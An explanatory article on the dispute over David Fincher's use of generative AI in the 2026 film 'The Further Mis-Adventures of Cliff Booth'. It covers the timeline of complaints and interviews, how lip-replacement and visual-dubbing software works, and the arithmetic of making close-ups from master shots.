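# David Fincher's case for AI in filmmaking and the dispute over "The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth"

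## What happened in November 2026?

*The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* is a 2026 film that David Fincher directed for Netflix from a screenplay by Quentin Tarantino. It is a sequel to Tarantino's *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* (2019). Brad Pitt returns as the stuntman Cliff Booth, a role for which he won an Academy Award in the earlier film.

From 19 November 2026, people who had been to early screenings complained that Fincher had used generative AI, and had used it noticeably badly. In interviews published over the same two weeks, Fincher defended the technology and disclosed a growing number of uses for it in the film. Many news reports presented the interviews as his response to the complaints, but the dates do not support that reading for those published up to 25 November. The timing affects whether his remarks are understood as a director discussing his tools before a release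 or as a reply to an accusation.

### The film and its release

Fincher, who is 64 and directed *Se7en*, *Fight Club* and *The Social Network*, has a reputation for perfectionism and for digital effects that audiences never notice. In *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Landymore (2026) praised his "invisible" effects and described the new film as a striking fall from that standard.

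Filming began in July 2025 and ended in mid-January 2026. Ruimy (2026), in *‘The Adventures of Cliff Booth’ Wraps Six-Month Production*, took the end date from an Instagram post by Jarred Land, the president of the camera maker RED Digital Cinema. Ruimy noted that Netflix had still not confirmed the film existed at that point.

The company announced on 20 May that the film would play exclusively in IMAX cinemas for two weeks from 25 November and stream on Netflix from 23 December (Iversen, 2026, *David Fincher’s Newest Film Will Premiere in IMAX Before Debuting on Netflix*). The story is set in 1977. The cast also includes Elizabeth Debicki, Scott Caan and Carla Gugino, and two of Fincher's regular collaborators worked on the film, the cinematographer Erik Messerschmidt and the production designer Donald Graham Burt. Judging by the dates of news items in mxdwn Movies' *David Fincher Archives*,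 the official title was released in August and a trailer was available by 21 September.

These dates limited who could judge the accusations. Before 25 November, only preview audiences had seen the whole film. For the next four weeks, Netflix subscribers who couldn't get to an IMAX screening had little to judge by except the trailer and other people's descriptions.

The argument also uses film-set terms. A crew films a scene in pieces. Each position of the camera and lights is a *setup*, and each filmed run from that position is a *take*. Fincher often asks for dozens of takes. A *master shot* is a wide shot that covers the whole scene. The crew then films *coverage*, the closer shots that let the editor cut from one face to another. If a passing aircraft or a slurred word spoils a line, the actor can record it again in a studio. This is called *automated dialogue replacement* (ADR), or looping,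 although an actor still has to speak the line.

*Visual effects* (VFX) are changes artists make to filmed images after shooting, from erasing a safety wire to building a street. *Generative AI* is software that has learned from many examples to produce new images, video or sound, whereas ordinary editing selects and rearranges what the camera and microphones recorded. The two categories overlap when an artist uses a generative model to make an effect, such as adding fire to a shot. Artists also make effects without AI, so a bad effect does not prove that AI produced it.

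### The first complaints

The *Los Angeles Times* ran an interview with Fincher on 19 November as part of its holiday film preview. According to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations*, he told the newspaper, "I'm not a Luddite, so I don't fear the unknown." He argued that people have painted for 40,000 years and that it made no sense to tell an art form only a hundred years old to stop developing. His example was the ability to change the colour of a person's eyes. "Well, it exists," he said. "Should we not use it?"

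Several outlets read this as a statement about AI, and in spirit it probably was, but taken literally it defends digital tools in general. Colourists could change an actor's eyes long before generative models existed, and in the passage the press quoted, Fincher did not say he had used such models on *Cliff Booth*.

Complaints began appearing on X the same day, Landymore reported. Later articles repeatedly cited one by Patrick Tomasso, an independent filmmaker and critic with a large following on YouTube. He wrote that he had left his screening "completely gutted", and he ranked the film's "blatant and egregious" use of AI among the worst he had seen in a studio production. In a separate post, he listed the faults that had convinced him, including faces that changed mid-scene, and said the use of AI was obvious even in the trailer. Another user, who claimed to work in visual effects, found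 the amount of AI absurd.

The coincidence in timing made the interview look more provocative than it was. Newspapers prepare seasonal previews in advance, so Fincher could hardly have been replying to posts that went up on the day of publication.

Within a day, the entertainment press had connected the two stories. The A.V. Club reported on 20 November that it had asked Netflix for comment. It also cited a review on the site *Next Best Picture*, whose critic found the generative AI "noticeably distracting" in key moments. It reported that the film credits a "generative consultant", linking to a viewer's comment on the film site Letterboxd. If the viewer described the credit accurately, it is stronger evidence than anyone's impression of the images that generative tools played some part in the production, but it doesn't show which shots, if any, contain AI-generated material.

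Anyone who followed the trade news had reason to expect AI in this film eight months before the first complaint. In March, Bloomberg reported on InterPositive, the AI post-production company that Ben Affleck founded and Netflix bought in 2026. A passage of the report quoted by The A.V. Club connected InterPositive with "an upcoming film starring Brad Pitt", and Landymore's paraphrase of the report named Fincher as a user of the company's tools. In October, Netflix said that as many as 300 of its productions had used AI. The A.V. Club counted *Cliff Booth* as the latest of several Netflix films to draw the same accusation, after Danny Boyle's *Ink* and Affleck's *Animals*.

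The AI dispute did not dominate the first reviews. Yee (2026), in *David Fincher Says He’s No ‘Luddite’ When It Comes to AI*, reported for the trade site TheWrap on the evening of 20 November that some of the reviews published that week criticised the alleged AI. Tomasso was shocked that not all of them did. On 1 December, Landymore (2026), in *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire*, called the initial reviews "solid" and thought the controversy had since overshadowed them. That last claim is a journalist's impression of the online conversation, and is little evidence of how ordinary cinemagoers received the film.

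### The podcast of 25 November

The film opened in IMAX cinemas on Wednesday 25 November. On the same day The Ringer, a sports and culture site, released an episode of its film podcast *The Big Picture* in which Sean Fennessey interviewed Fincher. This time Fincher connected AI with *Cliff Booth*. He described using it to fit an actor's filmed lips to a better recording of the line. He also imagined future productions in which actors would repeat a scene fewer times. *David Fincher and the Cliff Booth AI Snafu* (Lopez, 2026) dates the start of his disclosures about the film to that day.

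Several reports took the episode for a reply to the complaints. The Express Tribune made this claim in its headline, *David Fincher addresses AI backlash over Brad Pitt’s new Cliff Booth film* (2026), and wrote that Fincher discussed his approach "following criticism" of AI in the film's promotional material. Welch (2026), in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*, did not call the interview a response but opened with the controversy that "continues to swirl". Readers of either article could easily suppose that Fincher had heard the complaints and was answering them.

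Fincher and Fennessey spoke before critics had watched the film, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans*, which appeared on the day of the podcast. The A.V. Club added that neither Fincher nor Netflix had commented since the backlash began.

Only that outlet reported the order of events, without giving a recording date, but the published excerpts fit its account. In them, Fincher talks about lips, missed focus and hair falling across an actor's eye. He does not mention the faults on Tomasso's list or anyone's objections to this film.

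The podcast was a general conversation about method, recorded before the row, so it is unremarkable that Fincher talked only about lips. His silence about other uses of AI neither confirms nor rules out anything that viewers alleged. If he had already read that viewers suspected him of replacing whole bodies, talking only about lips would have amounted to a partial denial, and readers could fairly have held him to it when he later disclosed more.

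The Express Tribune also garbled a relevant detail. It reported that actors spent four to five days re-recording dialogue (ADR) to achieve the results Fincher wanted from AI. Franklin (2026), who transcribed more of the interview than most, reported nearly the opposite in *David Fincher Is All In On A.I. In Filmmaking*. Fincher mentioned the four or five days to show how little re-recording the film had needed. He said ADR made up "maybe five percent" of the film and that AI had helped keep the figure down.

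### "My last movie"

In the same episode, Fincher was asked about his longevity in Hollywood. He began by saying that his priorities had already changed, Stern (2026) reported in *David Fincher Reveals Why His New Movie With Brad Pitt Could Be His Last*. He then said, "In all seriousness, I could see this being my last movie," according to Galindo (2026) in *David Fincher Says 'Cliff Booth' Could Be His Last Movie*, which has the fullest wording of the remark. He said his reasons were that he was 64 and had been directing since he was 20, not that he hated the film or that "people didn't get it".

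Fincher talked about a possible last movie mostly in terms of being tired. In The A.V. Club's *David Fincher "could see" Cliff Booth being his last movie*, he recalled twelve-hour days on the production and said he did not want to work more than ten and would like to be in bed at eight in the evening. He also doubted he could still stomach an assembly line that puts eighty people around every piece of storytelling. When Fennessey pressed him to promise another film, he said "okay, okay". The A.V. Club took this for his usual sarcasm and did not expect him to retire soon.

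Some coverage nevertheless tied the remark to the outrage. Landymore wondered whether the two were related, while acknowledging that Fincher had headed off the connection. If Fincher spoke before critics had seen the film, he was presumably imagining a cool reception when he said "people didn't get it", though the words sound like a reaction to bad reviews. The backlash against AI cannot explain his weariness, but the weariness helps explain his interest in AI, since in the same conversation he recommended it as a way to slim down what he calls "industrial storytelling".

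### The statements that do answer the critics

On 28 November, The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t "Hurting Cinema"* (2026) reported that Fincher defended the use of AI in *Cliff Booth*, gave details of digital alterations and dismissed the idea that it was damaging the art form. He also said he did not understand why people's "bowels are in an uproar". His reference to an existing uproar shows that these remarks, unlike those on the podcast, came after the complaints and responded to them.

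Fincher disclosed more uses of AI as the interviews went on. According to Lopez, he talked first about dialogue, then about wigs and eyelines (the directions in which actors appear to be looking), and finally about inserting actors into scenes, which the *New York Times* reported on 30 November. Inserting actors sounds like a much larger intervention than mending a wig, but how much larger depends on whether they had performed for those scenes at all, which is unclear from Lopez's half-sentence on the subject. Lopez objected partly to Fincher's tone, finding him cavalier in admitting to all this, and noted that viewers were still picking the film apart on social media at the start of December.

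Two more quotations were circulating by then, but only one concerned the quality of the picture. Fincher said of his use of AI, "I'm fixing things you may never be aware of," which Landymore contrasted with the many instances that viewers believed they had spotted. Both can be true, because a film can contain hundreds of repairs that nobody notices and a few dozen shots that look wrong, though the repairs would not excuse those shots.

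In the other quotation, from an interview with the *Telegraph*, Fincher recalled that on *Se7en* he would not even let his cinematographer, Darius Khondji, set the camera for him, and he ruled out leaving that decision to a laptop. This responds to people who fear that software will take over the director's job, but Tomasso had complained about what he saw on the screen.

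## What did AI do in the film, and how does it work?

Fincher has explained fairly fully why he used AI for *lip replacement* in *Cliff Booth*. In this technique, which he calls "re-lipping," software alters an actor's filmed mouth to match a different recording of the line. Journalists have reported several other uses, mostly from his later interviews, and two leads come from neither Fincher nor Netflix. None of this identifies the program used for any particular shot. Published research shows how lip replacement generally works and how well recent systems do it, but Fincher's team may have used something else.

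### The reported uses

On *Cliff Booth*, Fincher combined the picture from one take with the line reading from another and used AI software to correct the actor's lips to match. A director who films a shot dozens of times will often find that no single take has everything he wants. The actor may sit down, hesitate and look up perfectly in one take but deliver the line best in another. Fincher says AI spares him that frustration, according to The A.V. Club. Previously, a director had to settle for one of the two takes or call the actor back to re-record the line (ADR), according to Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме* ("Fincher revealed exactly how he used AI in his new film"), a Russian account that draws on Variety's report of the podcast.

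Фильм Про also reports that Fincher admitted a few shots were still imperfect but was confident of fixing them. If the paraphrase is accurate, his team was still finishing effects when he recorded the podcast.

The extent of lip replacement in the film is unknown. Фильм Про repeats Fincher's estimate of about 5% for ADR and adds that AI handled the rest of the synchronising, but that doesn't follow from the estimate. Most dialogue in most films is recorded along with the picture and needs no lip correction, so the ADR figure can't be used to work out how many lines had lip replacement.

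The other uses rest on thinner reporting.

| Use | Where the information comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Lip replacement that joins two takes | Fincher, on the podcast of 25 November | Confirmed by the director; shots not identified |
| Fixes to wigs and eyelines | An article in Variety, as Lopez summarises it | Second-hand report of Fincher's remarks |
| Actors inserted into scenes | The *New York Times*, 30 November, as Lopez summarises it | Second-hand report; method and extent unclear |
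| Work by a "generative consultant" | The film's credits, by way of a Letterboxd comment that The A.V. Club linked to | Reported by a viewer; duties unknown |
| InterPositive's tools | Bloomberg, March 2026, by way of The A.V. Club and Landymore | Reported by journalists; tasks unknown |
| Repairs to missed focus and stray hair | Fincher, on the podcast | Imagined for future productions |

Fincher used the future tense for the repair in the last row, saying he "will be able to make sure" that a hair doesn't cross an actor's eye. He was talking about the same imagined production in which software would make close-ups from wide shots. He may have made such repairs on *Cliff Booth* as well, but these remarks don't establish it.

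According to Фильм Про, Fincher also said on the podcast that people should go on making things such as unusual wigs, cobwebs, smoke and aged sets by hand. That is compatible with the wig repairs if a wigmaker made the wig and software later hid a fault that the camera had picked up.

### Why two takes don't fit together

If an editor lays the better recording over the better picture, the two quickly fall out of sync, even though the actor and the words are the same.

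Film runs at 24 frames a second, so each frame lasts 41.7 milliseconds (ms). Suppose an actor takes 2.6 seconds to say a line in the take with the best physical performance, and 2.9 seconds in the take with the best reading. The line is 0.3 seconds, or about seven frames, longer in the second take.

Viewers tolerate some error in the timing of sound and picture. According to the International Telecommunication Union's broadcasting recommendation BT.1359, they start to notice at roughly 45 ms when the sound is early and 125 ms when it is late, or about one and three frames of film. The usual explanation for the difference is that sound travels more slowly than light, so people are used to hearing things slightly after they see them.

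If the editor lines up the first syllables and the actor speaks at a steady pace in both takes, the sound falls further behind the lips with every word. The delay passes 125 ms about 1.1 seconds into the line and reaches 300 ms by the end. Starting the recording early can't keep the whole line within the tolerable range, because that range, from 45 ms early to 125 ms late, is only 170 ms wide and the sound drifts by 300 ms. If the better reading is the shorter one, the sound runs ahead of the lips, and a viewer could notice in under half a second. These figures are rough, since the thresholds describe a constant delay and nobody speaks at a perfectly steady pace.

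Editors can shorten the recording by playing it about 11.5% faster at the same pitch or by trimming the pauses, but the pace and pauses may be what made the reading better. They can also cut to another actor's face while the line plays, but then they lose the physical performance they wanted to keep. Lip replacement changes the picture instead, so the recording can stay as it is.

The method changes only part of the picture. In the example, the mouth has to keep talking for seven frames after the filmed mouth closed. The actor's nods, blinks and breaths still follow the timing of the original reading, so a nod that fell on the last stressed word would now come up to seven frames before it. Software that redraws only the lower face does not correct this. The method should therefore work less well the more the two readings differ in rhythm.

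### How software redraws a mouth

Most of the published methods come from research on *visual dubbing*, which alters a speaker's mouth movements to match new speech, often in another language. The systems vary but have to solve the same problems in roughly the same order.

The program first tracks the face. In every frame, it finds fixed points such as the corners of the mouth and the jawline, then crops a square around them. *TBDub* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that engineers at Alibaba's Taobao built for livestreams and generated video. In their tests, the crop measures 512 by 512 pixels.

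The program then needs to account for the angle of the head and the light on it. An open mouth looks different from the side, and a lamp to the left throws a shadow across the teeth. Some older systems estimated head position explicitly, using a three-dimensional model of a face. Recent ones mostly use a neural network that infers angle and light from the surrounding frames.

A second network, trained on a large amount of speech, then turns the chosen recording into a string of numbers that describe the sound from moment to moment. The program can't treat each sound separately, because speakers start shaping their lips for a sound before they make it. In the word "soon", the lips are already rounding during the *s*. Li and colleagues therefore have the program use a short window of sound around each moment of video. The lips must also close for *p*, *b* and *m*, or viewers notice the mistake.

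The program next generates the new mouth. The most common approach starts by hiding the original mouth behind a *mask*. The mask in *Lip Forcing* (2026) is U-shaped and covers the mouth, the chin and the lower face along the jaw. The network generates the pixels inside the mask and leaves the rest unchanged. It uses frames from elsewhere in the same video as a reference for how the person's lips and teeth look.

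Most recent systems do the inventing by *diffusion*. During training, the developers add random noise to real video and teach the network to take it away. To make something new, the program begins with pure noise and removes it in steps. In the version that Li and colleagues use, each step follows the rule

x′ = x + (σ′ − σ) · v

Here x is the unfinished picture in compressed form, σ is its present noise level, and σ′ is the next, lower level. v is the network's estimate of the direction from the clean picture towards the noise. Since σ′ is smaller than σ, the bracket is negative, so each step moves x towards a clean picture. The sound and the reference frames influence v at each step, so the noise turns into this actor's mouth saying this word. Their slower model takes 30 steps, and a faster one trained to imitate it takes two.

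The program puts the new mouth back into the frame and softens the border so that no seam shows. For a feature film, an artist would also have to match the colour and grain of the surrounding image.

The last problem is that a mouth can look right in every frame and still shimmer in motion, because the program has drawn the teeth slightly differently each time. Networks reduce this by generating a run of frames together. A long line of dialogue takes several runs, though, and the picture can jump where they join. *From Inpainting to Editing* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses these jumps by starting each run from the last two frames of the previous one.

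Fincher's task is easier than dubbing in one respect. Dubbing researchers usually assume that only the sound of the new line exists, but a director who joins two takes from the same setup also has footage of the actor's mouth delivering the chosen reading, in the same light and from the same camera position. An artist could use those lips as a guide, or even copy them into the other take. The advantage shrinks if the reading came from a different setup, and disappears if the actor recorded it in an ADR studio with no camera running.

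### From Wav2Lip to the systems of 2026

*A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020) introduced Wav2Lip, the system that set the pattern for much of this work. Earlier programs could animate a still face or a particular speaker, but on ordinary moving footage the lips often fell out of sync with the speech. The paper attributes this to training that lacked a good check on lip movement.

*Attention-Based Lip Audio-Visual Synthesis for Talking Face Generation in the Wild* (2022) describes a system of three networks. One generates the mouth, a second checks whether the picture looks real, and a third, called the "expert", checks whether the lips match the sound. The expert takes five frames at a time, about a fifth of a second, and estimates the probability P that they match the audio. The generator's penalty is the average of −log P. A convincing match with P = 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1,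 while a poor one with P = 0.1 adds 2.3, so the generator quickly learns to avoid poor matches. The developers trained the expert in advance and then froze it, which keeps it from adapting to the generator's mistakes.

This produced good timing but rather soft pictures. Diffusion later improved the pictures, but both generations of software lacked ideal training material. Ideally, a developer would train the network on pairs of videos that show the same performance and differ only in the lips. Real footage contains no such pairs, because no actor can repeat a take exactly while changing only the words.

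Developers got round this with the mask. They hide the mouth in an ordinary video, give the network the original sound, and train it to restore what was there. Any video of someone talking will work, because the original footage provides the correct answer. In actual use, however, the sound is new. The cheeks and jaw around the mask still move with the old words, and the network can learn to infer the mouth's shape from them instead of from the sound. In a comparison by He and colleagues, who call this leakage, masked systems left mouths hanging open during silence because the original speaker had been talking.

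The mask also removes useful visual information. *Video Editing for Audio-Visual Dubbing* (2025) notes that masking hides details such as a hand in front of the chin, the blur of a moving head, and shadows on the lower face. The program has to estimate them from other frames.

X-Dub, the system in *From Inpainting to Editing*, uses a masked program only to make training pairs. That program imperfectly alters a real video so that the speaker appears to say different words. The developers then train a second network to turn the altered copy back into the real video, given the original sound. The second network uses the whole frame, without a mask, and its target is always real footage, so it does not learn to copy the first program's mistakes.

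X-Dub's developers tested it on 440 deliberately difficult pairs of video and sound, with turned heads, covered mouths, singing and stylised characters. It produced a usable result for 96% of them, compared with 63% for Wav2Lip and 72% for the best of the other earlier systems. A masked version that the same team built on the same underlying network reached only 66%, so most of the gain came from dropping the mask and not from a more powerful network. The gap would probably be smaller for a drama with human actors, since some of the masked systems failed when they could not detect a face on a stylised or non-human character.

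Thirty people also rated the results on a five-point scale. X-Dub averaged 4.50 for lip sync and 4.40 for realism, while the seven earlier systems scored between 2.45 and 3.00 for realism.

*SyncEdit* (2026) edits the video directly with an existing model that generates talking people, without further training for the task. *VidDub* (November 2026) returns to the mismatch in training. When it replaces the speech in a training video, it stops rewarding the network for reproducing the original mouth movements, which no longer match, and scores the mouth only on its agreement with the new speech. This change raised the standard synchronisation score by 0.833. For comparison, X-Dub led Wav2Lip by 0.90 on one common test set, though with different clips. *VidDub* also assumes that the whole video and the whole recording are available before work starts, which is normal in film post-production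 but not in a live broadcast.

### How far to trust the scores

That synchronisation score comes from the same idea as Wav2Lip's expert. As *FacEDiT* (2025) explains, a network called SyncNet turns the lips and the sound into two sets of numbers and measures the distance between them. A smaller distance means a better match, and the program uses the distance to calculate a confidence score, where higher is better.

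Tests by Li and colleagues exposed a serious weakness in the score: it can be high even when viewers think the lip sync is poor. LatentSync, a diffusion system from 2024, scored 7.76, better than the 6.28 for unaltered footage. Yet the people who rated the same set of clips gave LatentSync 1.91 out of 5 for lip sync, the lowest mark of the six systems. The mismatch is probably due in part to LatentSync altering the mouth least when the researchers replaced the speech. Training a system against a network similar to the scoring network can also inflate its score. Li and colleagues treat the scores as a diagnostic, not as a measure of what people perceive.

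Human ratings are the better guide, though the TBDub team's came from only three people watching 38 clips. The TBDub models did best, with top scores of 3.85 for lip sync, 3.80 for visual quality and 3.78 for preserving the speaker's identity, on a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good. X-Dub scored 3.57 for lip sync, compared with 4.50 in its own developers' study. The two studies used different scales and clips, so the drop may not mean much, but each team's system came first in its own test.

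These marks can't be used to rate *Cliff Booth*. The clips included rough footage that no cinematographer would have shot, and the raters judged the software's output as it came. In a film, an artist can try a line twenty times, repair the best result by hand, and give up on shots where the software fails. Computing time is hardly an obstacle. Li and colleagues report that their fast model produces 7.13 frames a second on one graphics processor, so the 2.9-second line would take about ten seconds. Their slow model would take a little over two minutes.

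### What usually goes wrong

Teeth are the most persistent problem. They are small, hard-edged and different in everyone, and the lips cover and uncover them many times in a sentence. A diffusion model builds its picture out of random noise, and *EfficientSync* (2026) attributes inconsistent detail inside the mouth to that randomness. The inconsistency can then make the face look less like the speaker's. Li and colleagues describe upper and lower teeth fusing together, teeth showing behind closed lips, and teeth flickering from one frame to the next.

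*Identity drift* is subtler. The face remains plausible but gradually stops looking like the same person. Masks make this more likely because the program has to rebuild the lower face from other frames. In the study by He and colleagues, viewers gave the mask-free system 4.40 out of 5 for preserving identity, against 4.02 for the masked version on the same network. Some risk remains without a mask, and Li and colleagues warn that a program able to edit the whole face may also alter the skin, eyes or hair. Developers can make it keep closer to the original, but then it moves the lips less. There is little room for error with Pitt in the lead, because audiences have known his face for over thirty years.

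Fast head turns, hands near the mouth and cuts between shots also cause problems. So do joins between two pieces of speech, where the mouth may respond late, jitter or jump to a new shape. Directors who assemble a line from several recordings would regularly have this last problem.

Resolution is another problem. A 4K image is 2,160 pixels high. If an actor's face fills half that height, a mouth from a 512-pixel crop has to be enlarged to at least twice its size, or about four times in a tighter close-up. *Video Editing for Audio-Visual Dubbing* reports that existing programs for enlarging video did this poorly, and describes one built to sharpen only the altered lips. If the enlargement falls short, the mouth looks slightly softer than the skin around it, which a viewer might notice on an IMAX screen but not on a phone. Commercial tools may well work at higher resolutions than these research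 systems.

### Eyelines, wigs and inserted actors

Lopez summarizes the other disclosed repairs in only a few words and doesn't explain how Fincher's team carried them out. The general techniques are familiar from visual effects, with or without AI.

An eyeline goes wrong when an actor looks at the wrong spot, which happens easily when the other character is absent and the actor speaks to a mark on a stand. If the mark is two metres away and 20 centimetres too far to one side, the gaze is off by about six degrees. The artist then has to move each iris by a little over one millimetre, or about six pixels on a face that fills half the height of a 4K frame. Software tracks the eyes, shifts or redraws the irises, and fills in the white that they uncover. It must also keep the reflections of the lamps where they were, because those depend on the lights and not on the direction of the gaze. The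 change is tiny, but people are very good at telling where someone is looking, so both the error and a clumsy correction stand out. If the error is large, the artist would have to rebuild much of the face, because people turn their heads to look at something well to one side.

A wig is usually easiest to spot at the edge, where a band of fine lace meets the forehead. An artist can paint a clean hairline on one frame and have software carry it through the shot as the head moves. A generative model can instead fill in the strip based on the skin and hair on either side. Loose strands make both approaches harder. They are partly transparent, always moving, and thinner than a pixel in places, so a model tends to smear them or change the hairline slightly from frame to frame.

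Inserting an actor into a scene can mean two very different operations. In the first, the crew films the actor elsewhere, often in front of a green screen, and an artist cuts the figure out and places it in the new shot. The perspective has to match, the feet have to meet the floor and, most importantly, the lighting has to match. A person filmed under soft studio lamps looks pasted into a sunlit street. *Lumen* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for adjusting the lighting. The model replaces the background of a video and changes the light on the person to suit, but tries to leave the person otherwise as filmed, so the performance is still the actor's own.

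In the second operation there is no such performance. A model that has learned what the actor looks like generates the figure and its movements. The result is a *digital replica*, a computer-made likeness of a real actor used for something the actor did not perform. Actors' contracts treat replicas separately from alterations to filmed performances. A director could describe either operation as inserting an actor into a scene, so knowing that Fincher did this doesn't tell us which operation he used, which is the most important question.

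### The InterPositive connection

InterPositive is the only AI supplier that reporters have linked to the film. The link is plausible because the film finished shooting in mid-January and would normally have been in post-production when Bloomberg's report appeared in March. It is still uncertain, because the words quoted from Bloomberg would fit any forthcoming film with Pitt, and only Landymore's paraphrase names Fincher.

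Landymore calls InterPositive's products AI-powered post-production tools, meaning tools for working on footage after it has been shot. That description would cover every repair in this section and much ordinary editing. The A.V. Club calls the company "ethical", in quotation marks. The word presumably echoes a claim about how InterPositive developed its models, but readers can't tell from it whose footage the models were trained on. Training on other people's films would raise many more questions of ownership than training on a single production's own takes.

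Nothing published so far connects InterPositive specifically to the lip replacement. The "generative consultant" may have used InterPositive's software, another firm's, or several programs, as effects artists commonly do.

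## Could AI close-ups reduce the number of takes?

Most of the AI work that Fincher has described on *Cliff Booth* changed shots his crew had filmed. On the podcast he also imagined a production where the crew films only the master shot and software makes the closer views from it. He is probably right that actors would repeat each scene far fewer times. But a face in an ordinary master is tiny, so software would have to generate most of what the audience sees in a true close-up. The idea is more convincing for shots from the waist up, or for a crew that keeps a few extra cameras running.

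### The proposal and its wording

The A.V. Club published the fullest English quotations on 25 November, taken from Variety's report on the podcast. Fincher imagines "a world where you hire all the same people" and walk onto a set that craftspeople have built by hand. He says, "You shoot the master 20, 25 times till you get worked out exactly." AI would deal with faults that might otherwise force another take, such as missed focus or a hair across the eye. He says the result would still be "based on real human, the way humans move", citing how people cross a set, take off a coat, or pull up their trousers before they sit. He adds that "People will only have to do it 15 times."

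The wording in other outlets differs slightly, but the meaning is the same. Landymore writes "misfocus" for "miss focus", and the headline on Welch's article reads "Based on Real Human Beings".

None of these quotations mentions close-ups, but according to a paraphrase in Фильм Про, Fincher would use AI for several jobs, including correcting camera movement and creating close-ups from footage the crew has already shot. The paraphrase fits the rest of what he said, because a director who films only the master needs another source for closer shots, and a hair across a cornea matters only when the camera is close. It doesn't specify whether he meant every close-up in a scene or just the occasional one that the crew had missed.

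His two take counts don't match either, though he may have been speaking loosely. Фильм Про gives the comparison as 15 repetitions instead of 50, and treats the 15 as a notional figure.

The phrase "imperfect humans" comes from The A.V. Club's sarcastic headline, not from Fincher. Of the two faults he names, missed focus is usually the camera crew's mistake, not the actor's.

The reports also differ on which work Fincher would leave to people. The Express Tribune includes ageing, costumes, lighting and set details among the things AI could adjust, which conflicts with Фильм Про's list of work he wants done by hand. Fincher's phrase about a "beautifully handcrafted" set supports Фильм Про's version, and the Tribune may have mistaken a list of handmade things for a list of uses for AI.

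### How many repetitions would it save?

If a scene needs a master and four coverage setups, and Fincher films 25 takes of each, the actors run the scene 125 times. The table compares that with three ways of filming less.

| What the crew films | Runs of the scene | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Master and four coverage setups, 25 takes each | 125 | – |
| Master only, 25 takes | 25 | 80% |
| Master only, 15 takes | 15 | 88% |
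| Master, 25 takes, plus 3 takes of each coverage setup | 37 | 70% |

These figures assume that each coverage setup would normally need as many takes as the master, and that each take runs the whole scene. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. A close-up of one actor is often easier to get right than a wide shot in which everybody has to hit their marks, and directors often film only the part of a scene they expect to use. If each coverage setup needed ten takes, the usual total would be 65 takes, and filming only the 25 takes of the master would reduce that by 62%.

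Using several cameras also shrinks the saving. StudioBinder, which sells production software, lists shooting with more than one camera among Fincher's methods, citing an interview about *Zodiac*. Two cameras could record the four coverage angles in two setups, for a total of 75 runs including the master. Shooting only the master would then cut the number of runs by 67%.

The master might also need more takes than it does now. In an ordinary edit it may be on screen for only a few seconds, so most of it can be flawed. If every closer shot comes from the master, its takes together have to include a good version of every moment for every actor.

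The good performances can come from different takes. Suppose each of two actors has a one-in-five chance of giving a usable run in any take, independently of the other. Over 15 takes, the chance that both are good in the same take at least once is 1 − (24/25)¹⁵, or 46%. The chance that each actor is good at least once is (1 − (4/5)¹⁵)², or 93%. A close-up usually shows one actor, so the editor could take each actor's close-ups from a different take, which makes 15 takes seem reasonable. When the master shot is on screen, Fincher would still need both actors to be good at once, or would have to join two takes, as he has done before.

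Repairs would reduce the number of takes even if nobody generated a close-up. If two takes in five fail only because of focus or stray hair, software that rescued them would cut 25 takes to 15. Those are Fincher's two numbers, though nothing he said suggests he had this calculation in mind. Across five setups, it would mean 75 runs instead of 125. The software would also have much less to do than if it generated the close-up, because in a real one a hair usually covers the eye for a few frames, and the frames before and after show what was behind it.

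Giving up coverage also limits the editor's options. On *Cliff Booth*, when the better line reading didn't fit the picture, Fincher's team first considered whether they could "cut away", according to Franklin's transcript. They used lip replacement when they couldn't. A crew that films only the master can cut away only to shots the software makes.

### What does a master shot record of a face?

Some large cinema cameras record an image 8,192 pixels wide. In a master shot that takes in most of a room, an actor's face might fill 2.5% of the width, or about 205 pixels. In a close-up where the face fills 35% of the width of a finished picture 4,096 pixels wide, the face is about 1,434 pixels wide. The software has to make the face seven times as wide and seven times as high, so it must fill 49 pixels for every one the camera recorded.

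The problem is much smaller for looser shots. The next table uses the same master.

| Shot wanted | Face as a share of the width | Pixels across the face | Pixels to fill for each one recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly closer view | 5% | 205 | 1 |
| Waist up | 10% | 410 | 4 |
| Head and shoulders | 20% | 819 | 16 |
| Close-up | 35% | 1,434 | 49 |

The first of these needs no AI, because an editor can crop it from the master. Enlarging a face to twice its width for a waist-up shot is fairly easy, particularly as the face moves a little between frames and each frame records slightly different detail. At seven times the width, most of the fine detail has to come from a source other than the master.

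If the actor's face is 14 centimetres wide, each pixel covers about 0.7 mm of it in the master and about 0.1 mm in the close-up. A human hair is somewhat less than 0.1 mm thick. A single hair across the eye would be nearly a pixel wide in the close-up and easy to see, but in the master it would cover about a tenth of a pixel and leave almost no trace. So the software would draw a new eye without the hair that Fincher complains about, rather than remove the hair, and it would work from an iris that is about 18 pixels across in the master.

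There is a simple mathematical reason why the software can't just work out the missing detail. Treat each recorded pixel y as the average of the 49 pixels x₁ to x₄₉ that ought to replace it:

y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₉) / 49

This is one equation with 49 unknowns, and a vast number of patterns give the same average. Neighbouring pixels and frames rule some of them out. A generative model picks one of the rest based on the faces in its training data, so the result may look natural and still be wrong.

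PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University released in 2020, became a notorious example. It generated sharp portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from faces of 16 by 16, and users soon found that it turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a portrait of a white man. A face 205 pixels wide holds far more information, so a competent program would not turn Brad Pitt into somebody else, but it could still get smaller details wrong, such as the lines beside an eye or the exact edge of a lip.

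Scans of the actors would remove part of the guesswork. A production can photograph each actor from many angles under even light and give the software the real pores, teeth and iris patterns. A star's earlier close-ups would supply some of the same detail. But a scan doesn't record what the actor did in a particular take. If a lower eyelid tightens by half a millimetre, it moves about five pixels in the close-up and less than one in the master shot. Tracking software can sometimes follow a sharp edge over a fraction of a pixel, so the movement isn't necessarily lost, but focus, grain and shadow make it harder to recover.

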